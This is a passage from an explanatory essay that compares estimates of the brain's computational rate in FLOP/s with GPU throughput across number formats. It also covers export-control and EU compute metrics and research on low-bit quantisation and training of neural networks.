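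Idle synapses could matter much more. A count of spikes includes no operations for a synapse between spikes, but many simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that is 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, or 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes arriving at synapses.

The updates are wasted if nothing at the synapse is changing. A brain simulation that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009 updated its neurons every millisecond but its synapses only when a spike arrived. If a quantity fades exponentially between spikes with a time constant τ, a program can still wait for the next spike and calculate the whole decline at once, because after a gap of t the quantity has fallen to e^(−t/τ) of its starting value.

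Idle synapses can't be skipped when their chemistry responds continuously to their surroundings in ways that no simple formula describes, which may be true of some of the chemistry of learning. For ordinary transmission, there is a strong case for leaving idle synapses out of the count of necessary operations. But a GPU may still have to process many of the zeros that represent them, which affects how much of its speed is usable.

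### Forty operations for one response

When a spike arrives at a synapse, ion channels in the receiving cell open and close over some 20 milliseconds, and the cell's voltage response rises and fades. For each arriving spike, Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate allowed 40 FLOPs for the response, one for multiplying by the synapse's weight, and at least 10 for learning, or about 50 in total. With 240 trillion synapses and an average of 5 spikes per second, the brain handles 1.2 × 10¹⁵ of these events per second, which gave him a minimum of about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

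The timing of the response probably matters, since two overlapping inputs can make a neuron fire when neither would alone. But two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the timing with little computation or leave it out.

If a neuron's synapses all respond with the same time course, their responses add up, so a program can add the weight of each incoming spike to one running total and calculate the rise and fall only for that total. At 10 operations per neuron per millisecond, this takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, regardless of how many spikes arrive. Calculating each of Sarpeshkar's events separately would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At the lowest event count of 10¹³ per second, separate calculations would take 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is less than the shared calculation needs.

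Sharing works less well if a synapse's response depends on the voltage around it. NMDA receptors, which are common at excitatory synapses, behave this way. They are also the main reason to think that dendrites might require far more computation.

### A neuron as a deep network

Dendrites contain voltage-sensitive channels, so several inputs that arrive close together on one branch can set off a local spike. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies. Simple models leave out these local spikes because they treat dendrites as wires that only carry inputs to the cell body.

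Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of the dendrites limits how much their computation can add to the total. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 FLOPs, and applying a firing rule to the sum might take 10, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which applies its own rule before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises to only 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even the most branched neuron would take only about 11 times as many operations as one without branches.

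Carlsmith points out that this comparison assumes a model that already processes every input at every time step, whereas his budget counts only spikes. If each of the neuron's 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, the neuron receives an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. A hundred branches that each take 11 FLOPs per millisecond would raise this to about 1,100 FLOPs per millisecond, and the total for the whole brain from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Published models often use fewer branches, and a program might skip branches that aren't receiving spikes, since a branch with ten such synapses receives one only every 100 milliseconds on average.

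A much higher figure comes from a study David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published in 2021. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output. In the 2020 version of their preprint, they needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer to make good predictions at a resolution of one millisecond. That network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage. When they removed the NMDA receptors' voltage-dependent currents from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

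Carlsmith calculated how much computation the larger network would take. At each millisecond, its first layer processes 35 milliseconds of input from 1,278 synapses into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiply-accumulates. The other six layers take 3.4 million. Rounding the total up to 10 million gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. Skipping idle synapses would remove most of the work in the first layer, where nearly all the inputs are zero, but the other layers would still take about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

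This may not be what the brain requires, for three reasons. Beniaguev and colleagues regard it as an upper bound, because a smaller network they hadn't found might do as well. They predicted the voltage and every spike very precisely, and the brain may not depend on such detail. They were also predicting the behavior of a simulated cell rather than a living one.

A more fundamental objection is that predicting a system can take much more computation than the system usefully performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed avoiding this objection by training a single real neuron to do something that takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn to do this, but if one did, the high estimates would become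 much more credible.

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers reached a similar total by a different method. He compared a neuron to a convolutional network, an artificial network that applies the same small set of weights across its input. In his analogy, synapses are the input layer, and a dendritic spike works much like a step that keeps only the strongest signal in each neighbourhood. His estimate was 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he regarded as a lower bound because it left out most of the cell's chemistry.

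Dettmers's starting figures are hard to reconcile. He gives the brain about 10 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, or roughly 116 synapses per neuron, but he also gives an average of 5,000 to 15,000 synapses for neurons in the cerebrum and 25,000 for those in the cerebellum. He puts the average firing rate at about 200 per second, more than 100 times the rate that Lennie calculated would exhaust the brain's energy supply. His argument that dendrites process information has held up better than his arithmetic, but it doesn't establish how many FLOPs that processing is equivalent to.

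### Counting at too low a level

Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his range stronger than those for figures above it. One argument for lower figures is the pooling described in the previous section. He cites a study in which the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons mostly varied along about ten dimensions, so a model might need to track only about ten quantities. He didn't have time to investigate how much computation this could save.

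Applying the same method to a computer shows how large the overestimate can be. An engineer who had never seen a V100, a GPU released in 2017, might count one FLOP every time a transistor could switch. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second, giving an estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times fewer. Counting spikes at synapses could be the same mistake, if many spikes together carry out one useful step. But counting at too high a level could leave out essential parts and give too low an estimate, so the example shows only that the error could be very large.

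### Other estimates on the same footing

Cannell's estimate in *Brain Efficiency* uses the method closest to Carlsmith's. He assumes about 0.5 events per synapse per second and counts each as one analogue multiplication or a few operations, at roughly 5 to 8 bits. His total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per second, which is 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the first section comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He thinks Carlsmith's range for synaptic events is too cautious, narrows it to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second, and allows one FLOP per event. He calls the result very conservative because he doesn't expect a good program to imitate the brain neuron by neuron. A chip can do in one step what takes a large group of slow, simple cells. His bound therefore applies to performing the brain's tasks, not to simulating its cells.

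In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate the brain at different levels of detail. AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered most plausible: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for the electrical behaviour within each cell, and 10²⁵ for the cell's metabolism as well. The lowest of these is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, largely because Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith also noticed that their assumptions of 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOPs per update and 1,000 updates per second multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸.

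AI Impacts based its estimate on communication instead of arithmetic. It used traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can follow links in a network. The eight supercomputers it compared reached around 1.7 billion traversed edges per second for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second and has the same ratio, it performs about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio. Supercomputer ratings also normally refer to 64-bit arithmetic, so the result isn't comparable with a count of 8-bit operations.

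| Estimate | FLOP/s | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, synapses only | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | One 8-bit FLOP per event |
| Carlsmith, whole brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Firing decisions, learning and up to 100 FLOPs per event |
| Byrnes | At most 10¹⁴ | One FLOP per event |
| Cannell, *Brain Efficiency* | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ | A few operations per event at about 5 to 8 bits |
| AI Impacts, from communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Links followed per second, converted at a supercomputer's ratio |
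| Sarpeshkar | At least 6 × 10¹⁶ | About 50 FLOPs per event at 5 spikes per second |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | Simulation, from spiking neurons to metabolism |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | Each neuron as a convolutional network |

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (both 2026) add no independent evidence, since one uses Carlsmith's figure and the other uses a unit chosen for convenience.

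Current attempts to emulate brains can't yet settle which count is right. A GPU could run the roundworm's nervous system under every neuron model above. Hodgkin–Huxley models of all 302 neurons would take about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, and even a deep network for each neuron would take only 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, well within the V100's 10¹⁴. A faithful simulation of the worm would help more than a faster chip, because researchers could simplify it step by step and see when its behaviour broke down.

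### How much of the uncertainty is precision?

Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000 without accounting for the choice of bit width. Using 4 bits instead of 8 halves the number of bits a machine has to handle, a difference of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Using 32 bits instead of 4 multiplies it by eight, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. The size of a digital multiplier grows roughly with the square of the bit width, so for multiplication alone these differences could double to 0.6 and 1.8 orders of magnitude.

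The table compares this with the other assumptions. The rows overlap, so the last column can't be added up. For example, updating idle synapses already replaces the firing rate with a fixed number of steps. Still, finding out what dendrites do would narrow the estimate more than measuring synapses to another bit of precision.

| Assumption | Alternatives | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, within the range measured in synapses | 4 or 8 bits | 0.3 |
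| Precision, across common number formats | 4 to 32 bits | 0.9 |
| Randomness | One or two operations per event | 0.3 |
| Number of synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 to 1 per second, or up to 10 if the energy estimates are wrong | 1 to 2 |
| Synaptic response | 1 to 100 operations per event | 2 |
| Learning | 1 to 100 operations per event | 2 |
| Idle synapses | Skip them, or update each one every millisecond | 3 to 4 |
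| Firing decisions | ReLU to Hodgkin–Huxley, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 4 |
| Dendrites | Hodgkin–Huxley to a deep network per neuron, 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | About 4 |
| Level of detail in a simulation | Neuron populations to single molecules, 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s | 28 |

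## How bit width changes the compute a GPU is said to have

Bit width changes the count of the brain's operations by at most about one order of magnitude, but it changes a GPU's speed by much more. NVIDIA rates Rubin, its newest data-centre GPU, at 130 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit ones. The two speeds differ by a factor of 269, or 2.4 orders of magnitude, so anyone comparing a GPU with the brain has to decide which to use.

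### How a GPU stores a number

A floating-point number has a sign bit, an exponent and a fraction. In FP32, the standard 32-bit format, the exponent has 8 bits and the fraction has 23. FP32 stores 0.7 as 1.4 × 2⁻¹. The exponent bits record the −1, and the fraction bits record the 0.4 to the nearest multiple of 1/2²³. More exponent bits allow a wider range of sizes, and more fraction bits put neighbouring values closer together.

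Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. FP32 also has 8 exponent bits, so BF16 has about the same range. The usual FP8 format for weights has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. The number 0.7 is 1.4 × 2⁻¹, and 3 bits can store the 0.4 only as 3/8, so FP8 rounds 0.7 to 1.375 × 2⁻¹, or 0.6875.

INT8 stores whole numbers from −127 to 127 and has no exponent, so software keeps a separate scale for each group of numbers. If the largest number in the group is 1.5, each step is 1.5/127, and 0.7 rounds to 59 steps, or 0.697. Because its steps are evenly spaced, INT8 is more exact than FP8 for numbers near the top of the range and less exact for small ones. For example, 0.01 becomes 0.0118 in INT8 and 0.0098 in FP8.

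A 4-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. Its magnitude can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, therefore divides numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block a shared scale, stored in FP8. If the largest number in a block is 1.5, the scale is 0.25, because 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. If another number in the block is 0.7, dividing it by 0.25 gives 2.8, which rounds to 3, so 0.7 becomes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

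| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | 0.7 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 0.69999999 | 0.000002% |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 0.7002 | 0.03% |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 0.6992 | 0.1% |
| FP8 | 1, 4, 3 | 0.6875 | 1.8% |
| INT8 | Whole number with a shared scale | 0.6969 | 0.4% |
| NVFP4 | 1, 2, 1 with a shared scale | 0.75 | 7% |

The shared scale takes 8 bits per block, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* compares this with MXFP4, an open format that averages 4.25 bits because it shares one scale among 32 numbers. With smaller blocks, one unusually large number affects fewer others. In NVFP4, any number less than 1/24 of the largest in its block rounds to zero, so a weight of 0.7 would become 0 if the same block contained a weight of 20.

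A format's name describes the numbers being multiplied, but the running total of their products usually has more bits. NVIDIA's Volta chips, for example, multiplied FP16 numbers and added the products in FP32. An "FP4 operation" is therefore only partly a 4-bit operation. Similarly, a synapse can have a different precision from the membrane voltage it feeds into.

### Four generations of chips

The next table gives dense rates, which assume that the chip performs every multiplication. Sparse rates assume that it skips some. The A100 dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022, and the Blackwell column refers to the GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 systems. NVIDIA (2021) lists both dense and sparse rates for most of the A100's formats, and NVIDIA gives the chip's 4-bit rate separately. NVIDIA (2024) states in an early datasheet that the H100's dense rates are half its sparse rates, and NVIDIA (2026) gives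 the same rule for Blackwell. NVIDIA describes its Rubin figures as preliminary.

| Format | A100 | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose circuits | 19.5 | 67 | 80 | 130 |
| TF32 | 156 | 495 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 312 | 990 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | – | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| INT8 | 624 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 4-bit | 1,248 (INT4) | – | 10,000 (NVFP4) | 35,000 (NVFP4) |

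*Trillions of operations per second, dense.*

Precision explains only part of the gap between the first row and the last. FP32 runs on general-purpose circuits, while the other rows use Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step. The A100 performs 78 trillion FP16 operations per second on its general-purpose circuits and 312 trillion on its Tensor Cores, a fourfold difference at the same bit width. TF32 takes in 32-bit numbers but keeps only 10 fraction bits for multiplication. Rubin's speed rises by a factor of 17.5 from TF32 to NVFP4, both of which use Tensor Cores.

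On Blackwell, each halving of the bit width from FP16 down doubles the speed. On Rubin, FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as FP16. INT8 is also an 8-bit format, but Rubin runs it 70 times slower than FP8, and 20 times slower than Blackwell does. NVIDIA had already cut INT8 speed in Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded Blackwell. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, INT8 fell from 4,500 trillion to about 300 trillion operations per second so that dense NVFP4 could run 50% faster. A chip's speed at a given bit width depends on how its designers divided the circuitry among formats, as well as on how much circuitry each operation needs.

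Reducing the bit width does not always increase speed. In a presentation on Blackwell, Tirumala and Wong (2024) list 8,192 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle for one of the chip's processing units in both FP8 and FP6. A program that needs 5 bits for a synaptic weight would therefore run no faster on Blackwell than one that needs 8.

Circuits built for low-bit numbers can also do arithmetic on wider ones. Rubin can combine results from its Tensor Cores to multiply FP32 matrices at up to 400 trillion operations per second, about three times as fast as its general-purpose FP32 circuits.

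### Sparsity, training and inference

The sparse rates assume that at least two of every four neighbouring weights in a network are zero, which lets the A100's Tensor Cores skip half the multiplications. Engineers can often set weights to zero without making the network much less accurate. NVIDIA still counts the skipped multiplications, so the stated rate doubles. The positions of the zeros have to be fixed in advance, so this feature wouldn't let a GPU skip synapses that are only briefly idle.

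NVIDIA gives two NVFP4 rates for Rubin, 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference (running a trained network). The training rate is dense and the inference rate is sparse, so the higher rate doesn't mean that ordinary arithmetic runs faster during inference.

Comparing a new chip's sparse rate with an older chip's dense rate can exaggerate the improvement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported that Rubin's inference rate was five times Blackwell's, but this compares sparse Rubin with dense Blackwell. NVIDIA lists a pair of Blackwell GPUs at 40,000 trillion NVFP4 operations per second with sparsity and 20,000 trillion without, which is 20,000 and 10,000 trillion per GPU. Rubin's rate is 2.5 times Blackwell's when both are sparse and 3.5 times when both are dense.

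### How much of the growth comes from narrower formats

In 2021 NVIDIA advertised the A100's "deep learning performance" as 312 trillion operations per second, which is its dense FP16 rate. The figure it advertises for Rubin is 50,000 trillion, or 160 times as many. This growth has three parts:

160 ≈ 12.8 × 8.75 × 1.43

The first factor is the improvement at FP16, from 312 to 4,000 trillion operations per second, or about 12.8 times. Switching from FP16 to NVFP4 on Rubin multiplies the figure by another 8.75, and sparsity by another 1.43. On a logarithmic scale, only half of the growth comes from doing the same kind of operation faster. Narrower formats account for about 43% and sparsity for another 7%.

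Much of the rise in FP16 throughput from the A100 to Rubin comes from using more electricity. The A100 draws up to 400 watts, while NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in one of its Rubin comparisons. FP16 operations per joule therefore rose only about 2.8-fold.

The share of the increase from the A100 to Rubin that comes from narrower formats depends on which A100 figure is the starting point. The A100 could already perform 1,248 trillion 4-bit integer operations per second, and Rubin's dense NVFP4 rate is 28 times that.

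Bit width also affects older comparisons with the brain. In Carlsmith's example of an engineer who counts transistors, the V100 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is its 16-bit rate. Wccftech lists the chip at 125 trillion operations per second in FP16 on Tensor Cores but 15.7 trillion in FP32, which is about a sixth of 10¹⁴.

### Peak and achieved throughput

All of these are peak rates, calculated from a chip's design. Tirumala and Wong give 2,048 FP16 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle for each processing unit in the H100. The chip has 132 of these units and runs at up to about 1.83 billion cycles per second. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations gives

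132 × 2,048 × 2 × 1.83 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

This assumes that every unit does useful work in every cycle and that the chip always runs at its maximum clock speed, which it may not sustain under a heavy load.

Large training runs typically achieve less than half of the peak. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024, it measured 380 to 430 trillion operations per second on each GPU, or 38% to 43% of the dense BF16 peak. The same speed would be about 20% of the H100's FP8 peak, so a utilisation figure is only meaningful if the number format is stated.

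Training achieves this much because the chip uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory. The H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights. If it used each weight for a single multiply-accumulate, it would perform 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of one percent of its peak. To reach that peak, it has to use each weight almost 300 times per fetch. Programs usually do this by processing many inputs together.

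NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per weight, so a chip can fetch 3.6 times as many weights per second as at 16 bits. But Rubin's arithmetic speeds up by a factor of 8.75. At the memory bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes per second that NVIDIA lists on its product page, Rubin needs to use each FP16 weight about 210 times to reach its peak arithmetic rate, and each NVFP4 weight about 510 times. A program that can't reuse its weights is limited by memory bandwidth, so it would run only 3.6 times as fast in NVFP4 as in FP16.

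### Multiplying operations by bits

Governments have had to choose a way of counting because some of their rules apply only above a certain amount of computing power. The United States uses *total processing performance*, or TPP, to decide which AI chips need an export licence. The Commerce Department simplified its controls around this measure in Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is

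TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, each counted as two operations, and b is the bit length. The rule uses dense rates and takes the highest result from any format the chip supports.

The H100 performs about 495 trillion FP16 multiply-accumulates per second, which gives it a score of 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. In FP8 it performs twice as many with half the bits, so its score is the same. The A100 scores 4,992 at 16, 8 and 4 bits, just above the rule's main threshold of 4,800, and Blackwell scores 40,000 at all three widths.

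Rubin is an exception, with a TPP of 64,000 in FP16 but 140,000 in FP8 and NVFP4. Its official TPP is therefore 140,000, which overstates its 16-bit performance by more than a factor of two.

Under TPP, four 4-bit operations also count as one 16-bit operation. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, warns that one 16-bit multiply-accumulate "is not the same thing at all" as eight 2-bit ones. The work in a multiplication grows with the square of the bit length, so a chip would need sixteen 4-bit multiplications to do the work of one 16-bit multiplication. If the formula used the square of the bit length, Rubin's FP16 and FP8 scores would differ by less than 10%, and its NVFP4 score would be about half of either.

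The formula doesn't cover memory. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its licensing policy for China. It now considers applications case by case for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as NVIDIA's H200.

Export officials had earlier moved away from counting operations on short numbers. Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) dropped a measure that included them because it overstated a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The replacement counted only floating-point operations of 64 bits or longer. On their general-purpose circuits, the H100 performs 34 trillion of these per second and Rubin 33 trillion, so Rubin is no improvement by the 2006 standard.

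### Counting in H100s

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, often expresses computing power in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would provide the same peak performance. This is easier to picture than a FLOP/s figure with fifteen zeros, but the conversion still requires choosing a number format. The table shows how many H100s one Rubin GPU equals under different choices.

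| Basis for comparison | H100 | Rubin | H100s per Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, general-purpose circuits | 34 | 33 | 1.0 |
| FP32, general-purpose circuits | 67 | 130 | 1.9 |
| FP16 | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 |
| INT8 | 1,979 | 250 | 0.13 |
| Fastest format on each chip | 1,979 | 35,000 | 17.7 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 140,000 | 8.8 |

A Blackwell GPU is worth about 2.5 H100s in TF32, FP16, FP8 and INT8, so the choice among these formats hardly matters. On Rubin, FP16 and the fastest format differ by more than a factor of four, even among the formats that people use for AI. An H100-equivalent also leaves out memory and networking, which can make one large chip more or less useful than several small ones.

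### Counting every operation equally

The European Union counts the total computation used to train a model instead of the speed of a chip. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. They can estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of data, or from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

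Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is their peak FLOP/s and U is the fraction of that peak they achieve. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using Meta's measured utilisation of about 40% instead would lower the total by a fifth, which is within the 30% error the Commission accepts. Using the sparse peak by mistake would double the total.

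For a developer with a fixed number of chips and a fixed amount of time, the FLOP count depends on precision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10²³ FLOP is one sign that a model falls under the rules for general-purpose AI. At 50% utilisation, a single Rubin GPU would reach that total in 579 days with dense FP16 arithmetic and in 66 days with NVFP4. If each operation were weighted by its bit width, the 66-day run would count as a quarter of the computation of the 579-day run.

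There is still good reason to count this way, because training a model of a given size on a given amount of data takes the same number of operations in any format. The EU figure therefore describes the training run and doesn't change when a developer switches format. Lower precision can still make the resulting model worse, depending on how well the network tolerates it.

### A bit-weighted count for the brain

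The brain's TPP depends on which bit length we choose, though the measure seems well suited to the brain because it gives a synapse with a few effective bits less weight than a 32-bit multiplier. The earlier estimates give at most one bit for a single response at a release site, 4.7 bits for the stored size of a synapse and 6 to 7 for the membrane voltage. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second and one operation per event, these would give the brain a TPP of 100, 470 or up to 700, respectively. Weighting by bit length therefore adds as much as a factor of seven to the uncertainty about the brain, while a plain count of operations stays at 10¹⁴ per second.

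Bits also mean different things for a GPU and a synapse. On a GPU, b is the width of a stored number, including the bits used for the sign and exponent. For a synapse, b would be the number of effective bits, and each extra one takes about four times as many ions or spikes. A formula in which every bit adds the same amount of compute doesn't accurately describe a digital multiplier or an analogue synapse.

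Bits are a better unit for memory than for compute. A 4-bit weight needs a quarter of the space and bandwidth of a 16-bit one, not counting any scale factor it shares with other weights.

For arithmetic, it is clearer to count the brain's operations and use the chip's dense rate in the narrowest format that can represent the values involved. FP8 can represent all 26 synapse sizes estimated by Bartol and colleagues, because those sizes are 17% apart and FP8 values are 7% to 12.5% apart over most of their range. NVFP4 has seven positive values, or 2.8 bits, so it could cover only the lower estimates of 2 to 3 bits, and its uneven steps might not suit even those. On Rubin, the two formats differ in speed by a factor of two. Using FP16 to be safe would be 4.4 times slower than using FP8, and using the general-purpose FP32 circuits would be 135 times slower.

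## How few bits an artificial neural network needs

A GPU's speed in a low-precision format matters only if useful networks still work in that format. Rubin multiplies FP8 numbers 4.4 times as fast as FP16 numbers, and NVFP4 numbers 8.75 times as fast. If networks keep their abilities at 4 to 8 bits, these faster rates are the fair ones to compare with the brain. The brain's imprecision would also be less puzzling, because a synapse that stores one to five bits would be about as precise as an artificial weight needs to be.

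Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, networks that predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, which are mostly weights. The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts, averaged over a lot of text. *Perplexity* expresses the loss as a number of choices, so a perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

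### Rounding a finished network

*Quantisation* means rounding a network's numbers to a narrower format. The easiest method, post-training quantisation, rounds the weights of a trained 16-bit network. It usually leaves the *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, at 16 bits. The chip then fetches less data, but it expands each weight back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the arithmetic is no faster.

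Tim Dettmers, who made the 2015 brain estimate based on convolutional networks, later tested this method on a large scale. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters. At 6 to 8 bits, the models did about as well as at 16. Fewer bits made them less accurate but also smaller, so Dettmers and Zettlemoyer compared models that took up the same memory, such as a 60-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and a 30-billion-parameter model at 8. For a given amount of memory, accuracy improved as precision fell from 16 bits to 4, then got worse at 3. The largest models in two families scored close to chance at 3 bits.

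Accuracy also depends on how many weights share a scale. Using one scale for every 64 weights, instead of one for every 1,024, added only 0.24 bits per weight but improved accuracy almost as much as going from 4 bits to 5.

How well a model tolerates rounding also depends on how much data it has seen. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models and measured how much rounding increased their loss. They fitted this formula, where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits:

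extra loss ∝ (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

Training on ten times as much data multiplies the extra loss from rounding by 3.2, using ten times as many parameters divides it by 2.2, and removing one bit multiplies it by about 5.4. With few enough bits, this loss eventually grows faster than the benefit of more data, so training for longer makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding destroys more of it. They warn that their constants depend on the set-up, and their largest models had only 1.7 billion parameters.

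Developers now often train small models on enormous amounts of data. Kumar and colleagues put the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or about 12,000 per parameter. Such a model still works when its weights are rounded to 4 bits, but noticeably less well. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, found that Qwen2.5's average score on three tests fell from 55.7 to 52.2 with one rounding method and 51.2 with another. Its score on school-level maths problems fell from 56.8 to about 50.6 with both.

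Some developers accept this trade-off. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, write that leading models mostly kept 16-bit weights until a recent trend towards 4-bit weights, such as those in Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. They don't compare Kimi-K2 with a 16-bit version, so the example shows that a developer found 4-bit weights good enough, but not how much they reduced accuracy.

### Why training needs a more exact copy

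Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, many thousands of times. In the previous section's example, NVFP4 rounded a weight of 0.7 to 0.75, and the next value down was 0.5. Suppose each training step should lower this weight by 0.001. If the program keeps only the 4-bit value, the first update gives 0.749, which rounds back to 0.75. Every later step does the same, so the weight stays at 0.75 even after a thousand such updates.

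Engineers avoid this by keeping a second, more precise copy of the weights, called *master weights*. At each step, the program rounds the master weight to 4 bits for the calculation, then applies the update to the master weight. In the example, the master weight starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.001 per step. After 76 steps it is 0.624, just below the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.75, so the 4-bit weight switches from 0.75 to 0.5.

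The master copy also averages out noise. A program calculates each update from a small sample of the data, so part of the update is random. Suppose the useful part is 0.00001 per step and the random part has a standard deviation of 0.0001. A single update points the wrong way about 46% of the time. But over 10,000 steps, the useful part adds up to 0.1 and the random part to only about 0.01. This works only if the master copy can record such small changes. Near 0.7, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart in BF16 but only 0.00000006 apart in FP32.

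*Stochastic rounding* is another way to preserve small updates. It rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. It would turn 0.749 into 0.5 with a probability of 0.4%, and into 0.75 otherwise. The weight falls by the correct 0.001 per step on average, through occasional drops of 0.25.

Training can use low precision in two ways. *Quantisation-aware training* rounds the weights but still multiplies in 16 bits. This lets the network adapt to the rounding but makes training slightly slower. *Low-precision training* also rounds the activations and the gradients (the numbers that determine each update), so the chip can use its faster circuits.

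### Training in 8 and 4 bits

FP8 training was already widespread by 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). NVIDIA trained two copies of a 12-billion-parameter model, each on 10 trillion tokens, one in FP8 as the baseline and the other in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On programming tests, the NVFP4 model scored 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, a gap that NVIDIA thinks may be noise in the tests.

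NVIDIA sells the chips that run NVFP4, and its FP8 baseline was itself a low-precision network. NVIDIA also compared NVFP4 with BF16 by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, and the loss with NVFP4 was again about 1.5% higher.

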